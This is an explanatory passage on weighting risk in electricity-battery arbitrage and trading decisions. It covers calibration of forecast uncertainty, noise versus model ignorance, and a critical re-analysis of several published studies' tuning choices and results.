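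The operator can avoid both problems by correcting σ first. They divide each past error by the σ stated for it, square the ratios, average them and take the square root. This gives 1 for a calibrated forecast and 1.5 in the example. The operator then multiplies future σs by this number. This check needs much less data than a comparison of profits, since every day provides 24 hourly errors.

No λ can correct for a σ that is wrong in some hours and right in others. In the running example, with a penalty on every hour, the operator sells in the evening if λ is below 1 and at noon if λ is between 1 and 1.5. Suppose the forecaster states an evening σ of €20 instead of the correct €30. The evening sale now scores 50 − 30λ and the noon sale 30 − 20λ. The operator sells in the evening for any λ below 1.67 and leaves the battery empty above that, so it never chooses the safer noon sale.

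The price forecasts that Das and Schlüter used for their battery show how much calibration can change from year to year. Their coverage, the share of actual prices that fell inside the forecast interval, was 74% in 2021, 58% in 2022 and 83% in 2023. They do not state the intended coverage and mention 80% and 90% only as examples, so the next table shows both cases, assuming normally distributed errors. For example, if these were 90% intervals, they extended 1.645 stated σs on each side of the forecast. The 83% of prices they covered in 2023 corresponds to 1.36 real σs on each side, so the real σ was 1.645/1.36 = 1.21 times the stated one.

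| Year | Coverage | Real σ ÷ stated σ, if 80% was intended | λ = 1 acts like | Real σ ÷ stated σ, if 90% was intended | λ = 1 acts like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 74% | 1.14 | 0.88 | 1.46 | 0.69 |
| 2022 | 58% | 1.60 | 0.62 | 2.06 | 0.49 |
| 2023 | 83% | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 0.83 |

Whichever level they intended, the ratio of real to stated σ was 1.7 times as high in 2022 as in 2023. Their forecast errors also support this. The intervals had the same average width in both years, but the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) was €42 per MWh in 2022 and €20 in 2023. An operator who kept the same λ throughout would have been least cautious, relative to the real risk, in the year with the largest errors.

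Das and Schlüter attribute the poor result in 2022 to changing market conditions that their model did not separate well. The way they build σ may also have contributed. Their combined σ is supposed to include the uncertainty about which market regime will apply, but on most days the program that identifies the regime put nearly all the probability on one. On those days, the combined σ included almost no allowance for picking the wrong regime.

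### Noise and ignorance of the model

A forecast can miss because of noise or ignorance. Noise is the variation that would remain even if the forecaster knew exactly how prices behave, such as the effect of a power station failing that afternoon. Ignorance means that the forecaster has the wrong model or poor estimates of its parameters.

More data reduces ignorance but not noise. Suppose evening prices vary around a fixed average with a σ of €30, and the forecaster estimates that average from past evenings. The estimate has a standard error of €10 after 9 evenings and €1 after 900. The σ of the forecast error, which combines the standard error and the noise, falls only from €31.62 to €30.02. The operator can reduce the noise only with better information, for example by waiting for a later weather forecast.

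Old data helps only if the market still behaves as it did then. Das and Schlüter used four years of data for each forecast, but their errors still more than doubled in 2022.

The weight on noise reflects how much the operator dislikes uneven income, which does not depend on the amount of data, but an allowance for estimation error should shrink as the records grow. A single λ applied to the total σ cannot treat the two differently. The 9-evening and 900-evening forecasts have almost the same total σ, so they receive almost the same penalty, although the standard error of the average is ten times larger in the first.

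A backtest also cannot measure uncertainty about events that are missing from the record. An operator who tunes λ on two years without a price spike learns only how each weight performs without spikes, even though the record covers hundreds of days.

*UAMDP* (Koren, Peretz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for trading shares and managing a shop's stock that treats noise separately from uncertainty about the environment. The program holds a set of probabilities for the unknown features of its environment and revises them after every observation. At each planning stage it draws one possible version of the environment from those probabilities and plans as if it were true, so it tries a wider range of actions while its uncertainty is still high. In the version for smaller problems, the program estimates the σ of the noise separately before it starts trading and then leaves it unchanged.

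The user sets the limit on CVaR in advance instead of tuning it on profit. Koren and colleagues report that the Sharpe ratio in trading rose from 1.54 to 1.74 and that the largest fall from a previous peak roughly halved. The comparison is with other machine-learning methods, and the forecasts also improved, so the gain cannot be credited to the risk limit alone.

### Tuning on twelve days in South Australia

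In *Risk-aware battery arbitrage optimisation using Quantile-Based Price Forecast Error Adjustment*, a Griffith University working paper, Imannezhad, Soederberg and colleagues (2026) tried a mean-and-σ rule on real prices and dropped it. They model a 50 MWh battery in South Australia that can charge and discharge once a day, and they schedule the whole day at midnight from the market operator's price forecast.

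They first adjusted each forecast price by the mean of past errors plus or minus γ times the errors' standard deviation, σ. Here γ multiplies σ instead of the variance. Some errors were larger than A$15,000 per MWh, which distorted both the mean and σ and gave implausible prices, some of them highly negative. Suppose the forecast was exactly right on 27 of the last 28 days, and on the other day the price was A$15,000 above it. The mean error is then A$536 and σ is about A$2,835. With γ = 1, a sale forecast at A$100 counts as 100 + 536 − 2,835, or about −A$2,200, so the one day of exceptionally high prices makes the operator unwilling to sell.

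They also tried putting CVaR in the objective. Revenue fell substantially unless they tuned the weight for each case, so a weight tuned for one case is of little use for the next.

The final rule takes the errors in each half-hour over the previous 28 days and averages the worst 5% in each direction. It raises the buying price by a fraction of the upward average and lowers the selling price by the same fraction of the downward average. The fraction is 0.1 when the σ of the errors is A$100 per MWh and approaches a cap of 0.2 as σ grows.

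In the example with one extreme day, this rule raises the buying price by almost A$3,000 and leaves the selling price unchanged. The extreme error still has a large effect, but it discourages only purchases in that half-hour, which is sensible if prices may jump. A penalty on σ also discourages sales.

Five per cent of 28 days is 1.4 days, so each average of the worst errors depends on one or two observations. This probably explains why the schedule stayed the same when Imannezhad and colleagues used the worst 2.5% instead. When they used the worst 10%, revenue on the most difficult day rose from about A$93,300 to A$101,500.

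The test covers 12 days from 2025, chosen to include calm days, days with negative prices, and four days with extreme spikes. The reported daily revenues add up to these totals.

| Rule | Revenue over 12 days | Share of perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | A$776,190 | 55% |
| Risk-aware rule | A$711,688 | 51% |
| Risk-aware rule, with a real-time reserve on three days | A$857,232 | 61% |
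| Perfect foresight | A$1,405,699 | 100% |

The risk-aware rule earned more than the plain forecast on eight of the 12 days but 8.3% less in total. It earned about A$84,900 less on 2 July alone, more than the whole shortfall of A$64,500. The adjusted prices led the battery to charge and sell early that day, and it was nearly empty when the highest prices arrived late in the day. Without 2 July, the risk-aware rule was 3.4% ahead, and almost all of that lead came from 12 June. On the remaining ten days, the two rules' totals differed by about A$300.

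Imannezhad and colleagues report a gain of around 10% over the plain forecast, but this gain depends on the reserve. The battery holds back some energy and sells it when prices in two of the last three five-minute periods come close to the legal maximum. It may also bring forward sales planned for later. On 1 February, the version with the reserve earned about A$100,900 more than the plain forecast, which is more than its A$81,000 advantage over all 12 days. Without that day, it earned 2.6% less than the plain forecast.

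Several choices favour the reserve in this comparison. The total includes it only on three days with extreme spikes, although an operator at midnight does not know which days those will be. On 1 February, holding energy back reduced the revenue from the planned schedule from A$11,306 to A$10,700 before the battery sold the reserve. For 2 July, reserves of 5%, 10% and 15% of capacity earned A$102,487, A$122,678 and A$101,766, and the total uses the best of the three. With 5% on that day, the overall gain is 7.8%. A schedule based on the plain forecast could also hold a reserve, and comparing it with the risk-adjusted schedule would show whether the risk adjustment adds anything.

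They tuned the cap of 0.2 in the same way, comparing it with 0.4 on four of the 12 test days. The higher cap earned about 1% more on 1 February and 6% less on 2 July. They rejected smaller caps because these bring the rule closer to the plain forecast. However, the plain forecast earned A$64,500 more over the 12 days than the rule with a cap of 0.2, so there is no reason to prefer 0.2 to zero based on revenue alone.

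The cap has to be justified by lower risk, and they report that the average CVaR loss was about 3% smaller. Their CVaR is the average profit in the worst 5% of the day's five-minute periods, or about 14 periods. A full charge takes about 21 periods, so this figure mainly measures the cost of the battery's most expensive electricity and does not show how likely a bad day is.

The sample is too small to show whether the risk adjustment raises or lowers revenue. The risk-aware rule earned on average A$5,400 a day less than the plain forecast, with a standard error of A$7,400. The version with the reserve earned A$6,800 a day more, with a standard error of A$10,300. The four spike days provided 93% of the plain forecast's revenue, and the full method has at least eleven numerical settings, including the cap, the 28-day window and the size of the reserve. Imannezhad and colleagues chose the days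 to see how the rules behave in different conditions, not to estimate a year's revenue, and the study clearly shows how a risk adjustment can fail, as it did on 2 July.

### Taking over a weight from earlier work

Some researchers avoid tuning by taking the weight from another study. *Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty* (Neufeld, Sester and Šikić, 2023) maximises expected trading profit minus λ times its variance, and sets λ to ½ following earlier work by Stephen Boyd and colleagues. This equals γ = 1 when the penalty is written as γ times half the variance. The paper compares the result with λ = 0, which removes the penalty.

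Their program trades five large US technology shares each day, based on the previous ten days' returns. They trained it on data from January 2010 to September 2018 and tested it on three later periods, one when the market fell, one when it had no clear direction, and one when it rose. They used two models of the next day's returns. One gives more weight to past days that followed a similar ten-day pattern, and the other is a normal distribution fitted to the last ten days. The table shows total profit, in the study's own units, and the σ of daily profit, calculated by dividing the average daily profit by the reported Sharpe ratio.

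| Test period | Model of returns | Profit, λ = 0 | Profit, λ = ½ | Daily σ, λ = 0 | Daily σ, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, 68 days | Similar past days | −1.04 | −0.56 | 0.088 | 0.094 |
| Falling, 68 days | Normal | −0.38 | −0.57 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| No trend, 99 days | Similar past days | −0.32 | −0.27 | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| No trend, 99 days | Normal | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| Rising, 78 days | Similar past days | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.065 | 0.057 |
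| Rising, 78 days | Normal | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.071 | 0.065 |

The penalty lowered σ in four of the six cases, by 2% to 13%. It raised σ slightly in the falling market, when an investor would most want protection. The penalty increased profit in two cases and reduced it in four.

Neufeld and colleagues also allow for ignorance of the model by optimising for the worst distribution of returns within a chosen distance of a reference distribution. They tested four distances for each model, which, with the cases in the table, gives 30 comparisons between λ = 0 and λ = ½. The penalty raised profit in 16 of them, about as many as expected by chance. They write that the penalty changed the outcomes only slightly, but in the rising market with the smallest distance, it raised profit from −0.16 to 1.47.

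Periods of 68 to 99 days are too short to interpret such swings. The standard error of a daily Sharpe ratio is about 0.1 over these periods, and only one of the 60 reported ratios is more than two standard errors from zero. Their advice to choose a moderate distance has the same problem, since they compared the distances on the three test periods themselves.

A weight of ½ on variance approximates logarithmic utility, and so comes close to maximising the long-run growth of wealth, but only if returns are measured as fractions of that wealth. For an operator with €100,000 who measures profit in euros, the equivalent weight is ½ divided by 100,000, or 0.000005. An operator who used ½ in the battery example, with a known morning price, would score the noon sale at 30 − 50 = −20 and the evening sale at 50 − 450 = −400, and would leave the battery empty every day.
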